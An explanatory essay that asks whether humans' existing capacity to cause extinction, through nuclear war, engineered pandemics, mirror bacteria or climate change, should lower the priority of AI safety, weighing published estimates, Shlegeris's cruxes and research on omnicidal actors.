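# Does the difficulty of human-caused extinction affect how much AI safety should be prioritised?

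## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers compare threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, mostly to decide where scarce money and skilled labour should go. Much of this work is done by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists, who hold that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. Many of them rank long-term AI safety, meaning work to prevent an existential catastrophe from future, highly capable AI, at or near the top. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as nearly tied for first place in its guide *How we rank the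 world’s most pressing problems (and why)*.

There is a simple objection to rankings like that. If people could already wipe themselves out with the weapons and laboratories they have, then they live with a large danger every year, whether or not anyone ever builds a powerful AI. AI would be one danger among several, perhaps not the most urgent, and work on it would deserve less of the available effort than it gets. In steps:

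1. Humans could already cause human extinction without advanced AI.
2. So the risk of extinction from causes other than AI is high in any given year.
3. Effort should follow the size and nearness of risks.
4. So long-term AI safety ranks lower than its advocates suppose.

This four-step version of the argument is a reconstruction. Various people have asserted parts of it, but no standard text sets out all four steps. Issa Rice, who keeps a wiki on AI safety, has two lists where one might expect to find the argument. *List of disagreements in AI safety* collects the questions that most often and most deeply divide the field: when human-level AI will arrive, how likely doom is, how fast things will change, and which research agendas are promising. It does not include the question of how hard it would be for humans to kill everyone.

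Rice's *List of arguments against working on AI safety* comes closer. Its "opportunity cost" objection grants that AI safety matters but holds that some other problem is more pressing, for instance a risk that is "even more likely to kill us or arriving even sooner". Rice gives biological risks as an example. The four steps are one way of making that objection specific, but other ways don't need to claim that extinction is easy. AI might be far off, safety research might be premature until there are advanced systems to test it on, or some cause that nobody has thought of yet might matter more than everything on the current list. Rice considers opportunity cost the only objection on his list that is not totally weak, but he means only that a better cause plausibly exists. He has no particular one in mind, so his sympathy for the objection doesn't extend to premise 1.

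The argument is about where AI safety should rank among other priorities, so someone who makes it can accept that AI might kill everyone.

The argument can be reversed to criticise people who put AI first. If AI safety deserves top priority, and effort should follow the size and nearness of risks, then the risk from everything else must be fairly low. If having the means to cause extinction were enough to make that risk high, then humans must lack the means. So giving AI safety top priority seems to assume that it is hard for humans to cause extinction.

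Some people do hold this view. Michelle Hutchinson, in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), reports that many longtermists think a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what people intended) is by far the most likely cause of human extinction, because humanity is otherwise reasonably resilient. Hutchinson also points to a difference in motive, which is that humans tend to have goals for which other living humans are useful, and an AI might not. Someone who relies on this difference alone could accept that humans have the means to kill everyone and still put AI first without contradiction. The charge of inconsistency is therefore only as strong as the inference that, because humans could cause extinction, there is a high risk that they will.

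### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Civilisational collapse means the loss of organised industrial society, with survivors who might rebuild. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. People confuse these terms often enough that the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Existential catastrophe* opens by distinguishing them.

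The wording of the last definition has changed over time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently curtail its potential, as *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* follows Ord in noting that extinction is only one of several ways this could happen. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds the notion not completely clear and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The present argument depends much less on that choice than on the difference between most people dying and all people dying.

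80,000 Hours illustrates this with two nuclear wars. The first kills 99% of people, leaving about 80 million survivors out of eight billion, and civilisation recovers. The second kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only the present generation, but enormously worse if we also count the people who would otherwise have lived later.

What happens to the survivors also matters, because permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe and full recovery would not. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020) lists five possible outcomes of a collapse: extinction, permanent stagnation, repeated collapse, a "scarred" recovery that leaves the long-run outlook worse, and full recovery.

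Premise 1 is about everyone, so evidence that humans could end industrial society or kill several billion people does not establish it. The four steps also rely on an unstated value judgement that the long-term future matters a great deal. A critic who gives that future little weight would think extinction only slightly worse than the deaths of almost everyone. That critic could replace "cause extinction" in premise 1 with "kill most people", which is much easier to defend, and a supporter of AI safety could no longer answer by pointing out how hard it would be to kill the last 1%.

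The argument is about extinction, but the ranking it is used to challenge is usually a ranking of existential catastrophes, some of which leave people alive.

### Who could do it?

"Humans could already cause extinction" might mean that humanity could do it by accident, that a state could do it deliberately, or that a small group, perhaps even one person, could do it deliberately. Convergence Analysis draws similar distinctions for pandemics involving synthetic biology, asking separately about accidental and deliberate creation, accidental and deliberate release, and which kinds of actor to worry about.

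The distinction matters because having the means to cause extinction doesn't by itself make the yearly risk high. The risk of deliberate extinction also depends on how many actors have the means, how likely each is to try in a given year, and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Suppose ten governments could each kill everyone with certainty if they tried, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 100,000. If a million individuals had the same means and the same chance of trying, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would try within the year would be about 63%. Premise 1 is true in both cases, but only in the second is the risk "high" in any ordinary sense, as premise 2 requires.

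Accidental extinction, by contrast, would not require anyone to want it, only to accept the danger for some other reason. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a state that develops biological weapons to deter invasion, leaving the world one laboratory leak from catastrophe. Someone who defends premise 2 by appealing to accidents therefore doesn't need to find omnicidal actors (people or groups who want all humans dead), but does need to show that an accident could kill everyone.

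The argument also assumes that humans can already kill everyone. 80,000 Hours writes that engineering pandemics much worse than natural ones will eventually be possible, and that an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the population, but neither claim means that humans can cause extinction now. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a literature review, finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are as causes of extinction.

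Published estimates suggest how large the gap between a possible risk and a high one can be. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that some researchers put the chance of a biological catastrophe causing human extinction within the next 100 years at greater than 1 in 10,000 and potentially as high as 1 in 100. Spread evenly over the century, that is between about one in a million and one in 10,000 a year. This risk is appalling by the standards of almost any other safety problem, because everyone could die. But when biological risk is compared with AI to decide which should be the top priority, it counts as high only if the AI risk is of the same order or lower.

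### What would "ranks lower" mean?

The conclusion is as ambiguous as the premise. Premises 1 and 2 might imply that the absolute risk from AI is smaller, that it exceeds other risks by less, or that AI safety should get a smaller share of effort. People switch between these conclusions, but the argument supports them to very different degrees.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and everything else together, including pandemics and wars, has a 1% chance. If the figure for everything else turns out to be 9%, the gap between AI and the other risks nearly disappears, but AI's absolute risk barely changes. Even if the other catastrophes always struck first and removed any chance of a later AI catastrophe, the 10% would fall only to about 9.1%.

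The step from there to a smaller share of effort requires premise 3, which as stated is cruder than the methods used by people who rank problems professionally. 80,000 Hours multiplies a problem's scale by its neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and its solvability (how much progress more work would bring). So even if a risk grows, the next worker may do more good on a smaller one, if the larger risk already gets many resources or nobody knows how to reduce it.

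In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), Ajeya Cotra puts existential risk from AI at roughly 20–30% and from biology at roughly 1–3%, and considers AI "a lot more important overall". Yet she suggests that a number of generalists should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity, because biosecurity is much more neglected and has plenty of straightforward work waiting. If such a move can be right without assuming that extinction is easy, then ease of extinction is at most one factor in how to divide effort.

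### Shlegeris's version

The closest thing to a worked-out version of this argument comes from Buck Shlegeris, who reached the opposite conclusion. In January 2020, when he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, he gave a talk to the Stanford Effective Altruism club. He later posted an edited transcript as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. A crux is a claim that would change someone's mind if it turned out to be false, and Shlegeris gave five behind his choice of work.

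Early on, Shlegeris stated the nearness half of premise 3 bluntly. He said that if some other existential risk might strike within 20 years, and AI were definitely not going to arrive within 100, then people should obviously not work on AI safety. A guest objected that a nuclear war could start at any minute, and asked how one chooses among existential risks and whether there is some threshold of probability. Shlegeris promised to come back to the question. He never explicitly did, though he partly answered it in two later passages.

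One of them is his second crux, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system able to do all the kinds of clever things humans do, is plausibly less than 50 years away and is "the next big deal". By "big deal" he meant an event so disruptive that it makes no sense to make concrete plans for what comes after it, as would be the case if aliens were due to invade next year. He ranked other candidates for the next big deal by how likely each seemed to prove his claim wrong. Biosecurity risks came first, followed by stable dystopias, nuclear or great-power war, and whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer) in joint second place, then climate change, then supervolcanoes and asteroids.

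That list is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it looks, because Shlegeris included anything that might kill a billion people, and some things, like brain emulation, that need not kill anyone. He could have put biosecurity first without thinking that anyone could use biology to kill everyone.

His main argument for putting AI ahead of biology was that lots of people have jobs making powerful machine-learning systems, while very few have jobs working out how to kill everyone with bioweapons. He said, more or less, that there aren't that many really smart people who want to kill everyone. He found it really hard to imagine a world in which nobody tries to build very capable AI, but not that hard to imagine one in which no very smart person devotes their life to killing everyone with synthetic biology.

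This reply disputes the step from means to risk, not the claim that humans have the means. It is a decent reply where extinction requires somebody to try, but it is much weaker against accidents, since a weapons programme can employ many clever people who might cause extinction without wanting to. It also compares unlike things. The people building AI make it likely that AGI will arrive, but whether AGI would then kill anyone is a separate question. For an attacker with a pathogen, the intent to kill already settles that question.

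For nuclear war, Shlegeris relied on Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how long it has failed to happen. After n years without the event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the coming year and m/(n + m + 1) for the next m years. Counting 60 years of attempts at AGI, Shlegeris got 1 in 62 for the next year and around 40% for the next 50 (the formula gives 45%). When a guest asked why nuclear war didn't worry him, he cited the same rule and said that the world had had nuclear weapons for 80 years. But 80 years without nuclear war give a 38% chance of one in the next 50, which is hardly lower than the figure for AGI, so the rule alone can't justify ranking AI above nuclear war. Linchuan Zhang, who helped to edit the transcript, added a worry about anthropics, the study of how evidence is biased by the fact that someone must be around to observe it.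 If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years.

Shlegeris's own estimate was about 70% for AGI within 50 years, largely because many more talented young people were entering the field. Those timelines are now out of date. 80,000 Hours reports that the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus has fallen from 50 years away to five since 2020.

He gave about 60% to the second crux, that AGI is both soon and the next upheaval, assuming the first (that AGI would transform a world like this one). He gave 70% to AGI within 50 years, which leaves about ten percentage points for another upheaval coming first. He was estimating out loud in front of students, so this difference is weak evidence, but it suggests that long timelines worried him more than another upheaval did.

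In the other passage, Shlegeris answered a student who asked whether one dangerous or crazy person might eventually try to destroy everyone. He denied premise 1 for the present, saying that "so far no one has been able to kill everyone", but he took the worry seriously for the long term. He argued that humanity must eventually either stop some people from wanting to do it or stop people from being able to, and he thought regulation could probably achieve the latter. Governments already arrest people who try to make certain pathogens, and they might one day license the largest computing clusters for the same reason. A commenter linked this to Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, which imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be simple to make.

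In the comments on the transcript, readers debated what would follow if the second crux failed. One pointed out that Shlegeris was asking whether AI safety is the most important thing a person could do, which is different from asking whether anyone should do it at all. The same reader doubted that an earlier upheaval would make today's AI safety research worthless, since people can still make informed guesses about the world after it. Another commenter wrote that even with only a 2% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) within 50 years, they would still want a minimum of perhaps 20 to 30 people looking into it.

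## Could humans kill everyone today without advanced AI?

Shlegeris denied premise 1 because nobody has been able to kill everyone so far, but this is weak evidence, since very few people seem to have tried. It is more useful to ask what killing everyone would take, and how close existing weapons and technologies come to it.

People live in almost every environment on Earth, so to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach remote islands and mountain villages as well as cities. It would also have to outlast the survivors' food stores and leave every remaining group with no way to feed itself or raise children.

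About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A catastrophe that killed 99% of them would leave 82 million survivors, one that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000, and even one that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,200. The first and last death rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the first leaves ten thousand times as many survivors.

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to recover. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilisational collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. A critical review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses about 7,000, which is near the top of the range Ord cites. Causing extinction would mean killing more than 99.9999% of people if the threshold is 7,000, or roughly 99.99999% if it is 1,000.

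These thresholds are rough. A group can fall below the minimum and still recover, though with more inherited disease. Rodriguez notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But 8,200 survivors count as one population only if they can find each other. If they were scattered around the world in groups of twenty, they would be 410 separate populations, most of them at serious risk of dying out.

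### Would the survivors die out?

A catastrophe could also kill most people, and the survivors could then die out as industrial society collapses. Rodriguez asked how likely the survivors would be to die out, assuming that the catastrophe has already happened. She examined three cases and then estimated the point at which the probability of extinction passes 50%.

| Share killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction as a direct result |
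|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | Exceedingly unlikely, if infrastructure and climate are unharmed |
| 90% | 820 million | Very unlikely, even with ruined infrastructure and severe cooling |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | Fairly unlikely, even with ruined infrastructure and temporary cooling |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | Less than 50%, before counting damage to infrastructure or climate |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | More than 50%, before counting that damage |

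Rodriguez is optimistic partly because shops and warehouses would hold food meant for far more people than would be alive. This would give survivors a "grace period" of perhaps one to ten years to learn to farm and fish. Many wouldn't need to learn, since by her estimate one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers.

The rest of her case depends on there being many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. The same calculation gives 45% for 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% for eight groups of a million. But a 99% chance of leaving no survivors is hard to believe for a group of a million people.

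This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were even a 5% chance of something that killed every group at once, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. A change in the climate that made farming and fishing impossible everywhere might do this, unlike droughts or local wars, and so might a disease that kept spreading for decades.

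The Franklin expedition also gives reason to doubt that modern people would cope. More than 100 men were stranded in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for millennia, and the men died slowly because they lacked the local hunting techniques. Rodriguez discusses this and similar cases, but thinks that enough people already have the skills they would need.

All of this is informed guesswork. Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent five to ten hours on the section about surviving without food, water and power systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. Yet according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. She also did not cover the possibility of a second catastrophe, or of centuries of stagnation that eventually end in extinction. One reader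 of her post couldn't tell whether her conclusions were meant to apply if survivors kept fighting each other with weapons of mass destruction.

Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for premise 1 to hold. Even if extinction became more likely than not at 800,000 survivors, ten times the upper end of her range, a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99% of people to reach that point.

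### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of an existing technology that could kill billions of people. Kristensen and Korda counted about 12,512 warheads in 2023, of which Russia held 5,889 and the United States 5,244. The total was above 70,000 in the 1980s.

Nuclear blasts alone would not reach most of the world. The argument that nuclear war could cause extinction depends on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight. Rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years. In climate models, the cooling begins within weeks, affects both hemispheres and is worst two to three years after the war. Harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the fighting.

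Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. These estimates are among the most alarming in the literature, but even the deadlier war would leave more than 3 billion people alive, nearly 400,000 times the 8,200 at the bottom of the table.

Other scientists think the toll would be much lower. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects on the climate. The disagreement persists (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided*).

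*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies assessment requested by the US Congress, traces a nuclear war from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to harvests and society. The committee did no modelling of its own, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step. Nobody knows exactly how much of a modern city would burn, what the smoke would contain or how high it would rise. Many earlier studies assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, although about half is more likely. The committee's largest baseline scenario involves 2,000 warheads.

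Someone who thinks nuclear war could cause extinction can point to several questions these studies leave open. The National Academies committee excluded radioactive fallout from its scope. It also reports that the oceans might stay cooler for decades after the smoke clears, that ozone loss would let in more ultraviolet radiation, and that spreading snow and ice, which reflect sunlight, could bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. If farming stayed impossible for generations, a ten-year grace period would help little.

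But none of those effects would obviously kill the last survivors. Rodriguez expects fallout to raise the death toll without killing everyone or cutting fertility enough to threaten extinction. The dimming of the sun may also level off once the smoke is thick enough, so that doubling the soot would not double the harm. And some places, particularly in the Southern Hemisphere, would probably suffer less. *Extinction of the human species*, the 2025 literature review, concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The greater danger, according to the review, is that a war would leave the world much less able to deal with the next threat.

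### Engineered pandemics

Smith and colleagues (2009) found that disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 1–5% of the world's population, and Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. A pandemic that killed 90% of people worldwide would leave 820 million survivors. The 2025 review identifies no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

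Engineered pandemics are more worrying because their designers are not limited to what evolution has produced, and because advances in biology keep reducing the money, skill and equipment needed to make them. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low" without ruling it out, while Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

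The critical review of *The Precipice* explains in more detail than most why extinction by pandemic might be so hard. It lists five conditions, all of which have to hold, and gives a probability for each:

1. A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible (1%).
2. Making it becomes technologically feasible within the next century (10%).
3. Some person or organisation produces and releases it (20%).
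4. Public health measures fail in all major countries (10%).
5. Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late (10%).

Multiplied together, these give a chance of 2 in a million over the century, which is less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure.

The reviewer most doubts that the first condition could be met. The deadliest known disease that spreads readily between people kills about 90% of those it infects, far short of 99.9999%. A change that makes a pathogen worse in one respect also tends to make it milder in another. Even if a pathogen with the right combination of traits existed, its makers could not know that it would work without testing it on large numbers of people, which would be hard to hide. On the last two conditions, the reviewer argues that effective quarantine in a single country could be enough to prevent extinction, and that better biotechnology also helps vaccine developers,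 who greatly outnumber those trying to cause disease.

The reviewer warns readers not to take the numbers very seriously. The method still matters, because a long list of conditions can make almost anything look improbable. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

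Yudkowsky attributes results like this to three mistakes. Forecasters forget that each probability should assume all the earlier stages have happened, or they don't update far enough when they imagine it. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones, so each added stage lowers the overall estimate.

The first mistake might well affect the pandemic estimate. The reviewer says that each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold, but then treats the conditions as roughly independent. If somebody had built and released a pathogen capable of killing everyone, biology would have turned out to favour attackers far more than the reviewer expected, and it would be odd to remain 90% confident that medicine would cope. If we raise the last two probabilities from 10% to 50%, the total goes up 25-fold, to 1 in 20,000. If we also raise the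 first from 1% to 10%, it reaches 1 in 2,000.

So the method probably understates the risk, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. But 1 in 2,000 over a century is still small, and well below Ord's estimate. Breaking a forecast into stages also isn't a mistake in itself. One reply to Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters used the technique all the time. People can also overstate a risk by splitting it up. Someone who lists ten independent ways for humanity to die out, and cautiously gives each a 2% chance, ends up with a total of 18%.

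The third condition partly concerns whether anyone would want to release such a pathogen, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of capability. If we drop it, the reviewer's figure rises only to 1 in 100,000. Since the second condition allows a century for the technology to arrive, the chance that anyone could do it today must be lower still. Ord might not disagree about the present. He writes that the next hundred years of improvements should alarm us more than the bioweapons of the twentieth century.

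### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, about four years after the five conditions were set out, 38 scientists from ten countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their warning bears on nearly all of the conditions. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and it published a 299-page technical report to support its case.

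Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural life almost always uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria, might fail to recognise it or be unable to attack it.

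This makes mirror bacteria a more plausible cause of human extinction than an ordinary pandemic. If the fears are right, they could infect crops and animals as well as people, and persist in soil and water instead of dying out when they run out of human hosts. Isolated groups' chances of survival would then be linked, because the same bacteria would eventually reach all of them and still be there when they tried to farm. John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of them had found a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

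The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington disagrees. He told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. If he is right, the bacteria would probably die out in the wild long before their effect on human immunity mattered.

More recent discussions haven't settled the matter. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop where one speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views on it varied. Others thought natural barriers might stop researchers from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. Participants still wanted to know how quickly an immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive outside a laboratory. These were individual opinions, and the workshop did not try to reach a consensus. The World Health Organization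 considers catastrophic harm plausible, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, however, and Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still call mirror life hypothetical in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports expert estimates that it could be created within a few decades. Scientists writing for Think Global Health give a similar timescale and know of no one who still has the long-term goal of creating it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts. Humans today therefore can't use, or accidentally release, the most troubling biological candidate for causing extinction.

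### Climate change

Climate change is already happening and doesn't require an attacker. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5–4 °C, a narrower range than before, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely but still possible. A model by Schneider and colleagues (2019) suggested that if carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, a type of low cloud might break up and add a further 8 °C of warming, though they stressed how uncertain this was. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment of 16 tipping elements, parts of the climate system where a change can start to sustain itself. Six of them have a high likelihood of tipping at 1.5–2 °C of warming.

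None of this is a known route to extinction. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk is very low. Kareiva and Carranza (2018) argue that civilisation would also survive the loss of species, unless something as unlikely as a 90% loss of biodiversity occurred. Kemp and colleagues (2022), by contrast, call the worst climate outcomes "dangerously unexplored" and point out that warming could make other threats worse. They are right that a lack of studies isn't evidence of safety. But warming unfolds over decades, which gives people time to move and adapt, and humanity would need only a few habitable regions to survive.

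Several of these disasters together would be more likely to cause extinction than any one alone, but they still seem fairly unlikely to do so. Some of the worst mass extinctions in Earth's history probably involved several stresses that reinforced each other, and a country recovering from nuclear war would handle a pandemic badly. But Rodriguez finds extinction fairly unlikely even in her 99.99% case, which combines a severe nuclear winter with biological weapons. The 2025 review similarly concludes that extinction remains "a very high bar", even for several of these threats at once.

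### What exists now and what might exist soon

Premise 1 is that humans could *already* cause extinction, but the evidence that they have the means today is poor. Nuclear arsenals exist, but published estimates of the death toll from their use leave billions of people alive. Nobody has publicly shown that a pathogen capable of causing extinction exists or could exist. A secret weapons programme might be further along than outsiders know, but its scientists would face the same biological trade-offs and trouble with testing. This doesn't prove that humans lack the means, since all the estimates depend on judgement about events that have never happened.

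The premise would be much easier to defend with "within a few decades" in place of "already". Biotechnology is getting cheaper and more powerful, mirror life might become feasible, and states could rebuild the arsenals they have cut. The 2025 review suggests that technologies that don't exist yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction.

That change would weaken the rest of the argument, though. Premise 2 is that the risk is high in any given year, and a danger that arrives in the 2040s doesn't raise the risk this year. The danger might also arrive no sooner than advanced AI, in which case it couldn't be prioritised as the nearer one. And if AI speeds up the biological research, the result no longer counts as a capability that humans have without AI.

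## Who would want to, and does it take intent?

Even if humans had the means to kill everyone, the yearly risk would depend on who had those means and what they wanted. Émile Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In world A, almost everyone has access to several kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, but all of these people are peaceful. World B has only one such weapon, but the quarter of the population who can use it are psychopaths. Anyone who considered only the weapons would choose to live in world B.

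### People who want everyone dead

Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, describes four kinds of people who might use such a weapon deliberately:

- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that they must destroy the world to save it.
- The most extreme environmental terrorists believe that the biosphere can only survive if humans die out.
- Negative utilitarians think that morality is about minimising suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead don't suffer.
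- Idiosyncratic actors have personal reasons, like school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

Most people who might seem to want human extinction want something short of it. Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that anyone who deliberately caused extinction would have to want everyone else dead and also not care about surviving. That excludes most apocalyptic groups, as well as most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and then live in it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start a final war but expected its own members to survive. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 killed only themselves. Torres knew of no notable group that had met both conditions.

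Radical environmentalists show the same pattern. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilisation, not humanity. RISE, a group active in Chicago in the 1970s, wanted to kill almost everyone and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humans to die out but rejects violence.

Torres's test is a good guide to who would want extinction, but it misses people who might cause it by going further than they intended. If Aum Shinrikyo or RISE had obtained a weapon that could kill everyone, their plans to survive might have failed.

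Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, explain why the desire to kill everyone should be easier to find in individuals than in groups. Among 8 billion people, they think it almost certain that at least a handful will decide to exterminate humanity, whether because of depression, delusions or a private belief system. But one person would find this much harder to do than a group would, and the members of a group would usually have to share the motive. Family loyalty or a taste for excitement can draw people into ordinary terrorism, but would rarely lead them to accept the death of everyone. So the group would need one of the few ideologies that could persuade its members to accept it.

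Kallenborn and Ackerman name three types of people who might want to cause human extinction, which roughly match Torres's apocalyptic, ecological and negative utilitarian types. Each is dangerous only in an extreme form. Apocalyptic believers, for instance, are dangerous only if they think they have to bring about the end themselves, and most are content to wait for it. Torres cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41% of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, but this belief doesn't imply that they would try to cause the end of the world.

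Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group explicitly adopt negative utilitarianism, but in 2025 a bomber influenced by a related view, efilism, attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, with a conventional bomb. Efilism holds that life isn't worth the suffering it brings.

### How many there are, and what they have achieved

These examples show that some people want humanity to end, but not how many. Counting the groups that preach apocalyptic beliefs would probably give much too high a figure. *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* criticises researchers for using "apocalyptic" as a synonym for "religious" and for assuming that apocalyptic beliefs are always a group's main motive. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative article *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, Kallenborn and Ackerman call the motivation to wipe out humankind "by no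 means common among terrorists".

The evidence about capability is better. Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people and injured thousands, but did not start a war. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that such groups' ambitions have vastly exceeded their abilities. They think terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, because a direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of even a typical state-sponsored group. Their definition of existential harm includes a global collapse of civilisation, so the risk of extinction alone must be lower.

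They also warn that failed attempts are a biased sample, since a group capable of succeeding might look quite different from the ones that failed. But the record gives some support to Shlegeris's claim that few very capable people want to kill everyone.

States are far more capable, but Torres thinks they are unlikely to cause extinction on purpose because they generally want to survive. This is mostly convincing, although leaders make the decisions, and a dictator who expects to be overthrown and killed may not care much about what happens to the country afterwards.

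### Extinction that nobody wants

Torres suspects that far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. But intent also affects whether a catastrophe, once started, kills everyone. Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three stages: a catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone could keep pursuing the survivors. After an accident, nobody is pursuing them, so the harm has to reach them without help. Accidental extinction is therefore most plausible when the harm spreads by itself, as microbes do.

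That makes biology the best fit for the accident route. Torres points out that even highly regulated government laboratories have made a significant number of mistakes. A leak could cause extinction only if the laboratory held something capable of killing everyone, but its staff might have it only because they were working on a vaccine.

*Extinction of the human species* also lists accidents in physics among the human-caused threats. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares two calculations by nuclear weapons scientists. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and the first nuclear test in 1945 proved them right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the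 mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. He considers the risk from modern particle accelerators negligible, unless the analysis behind that judgement contains a similar mistake.

Escalation and failed deterrence apply most clearly to nuclear war. Deterrence works by making an attack suicidal, so it relies on leaders wanting to survive and understanding their situation. It can fail if a leader mistakes a false alarm for an attack, or decides in a crisis that striking first is the only way to survive.

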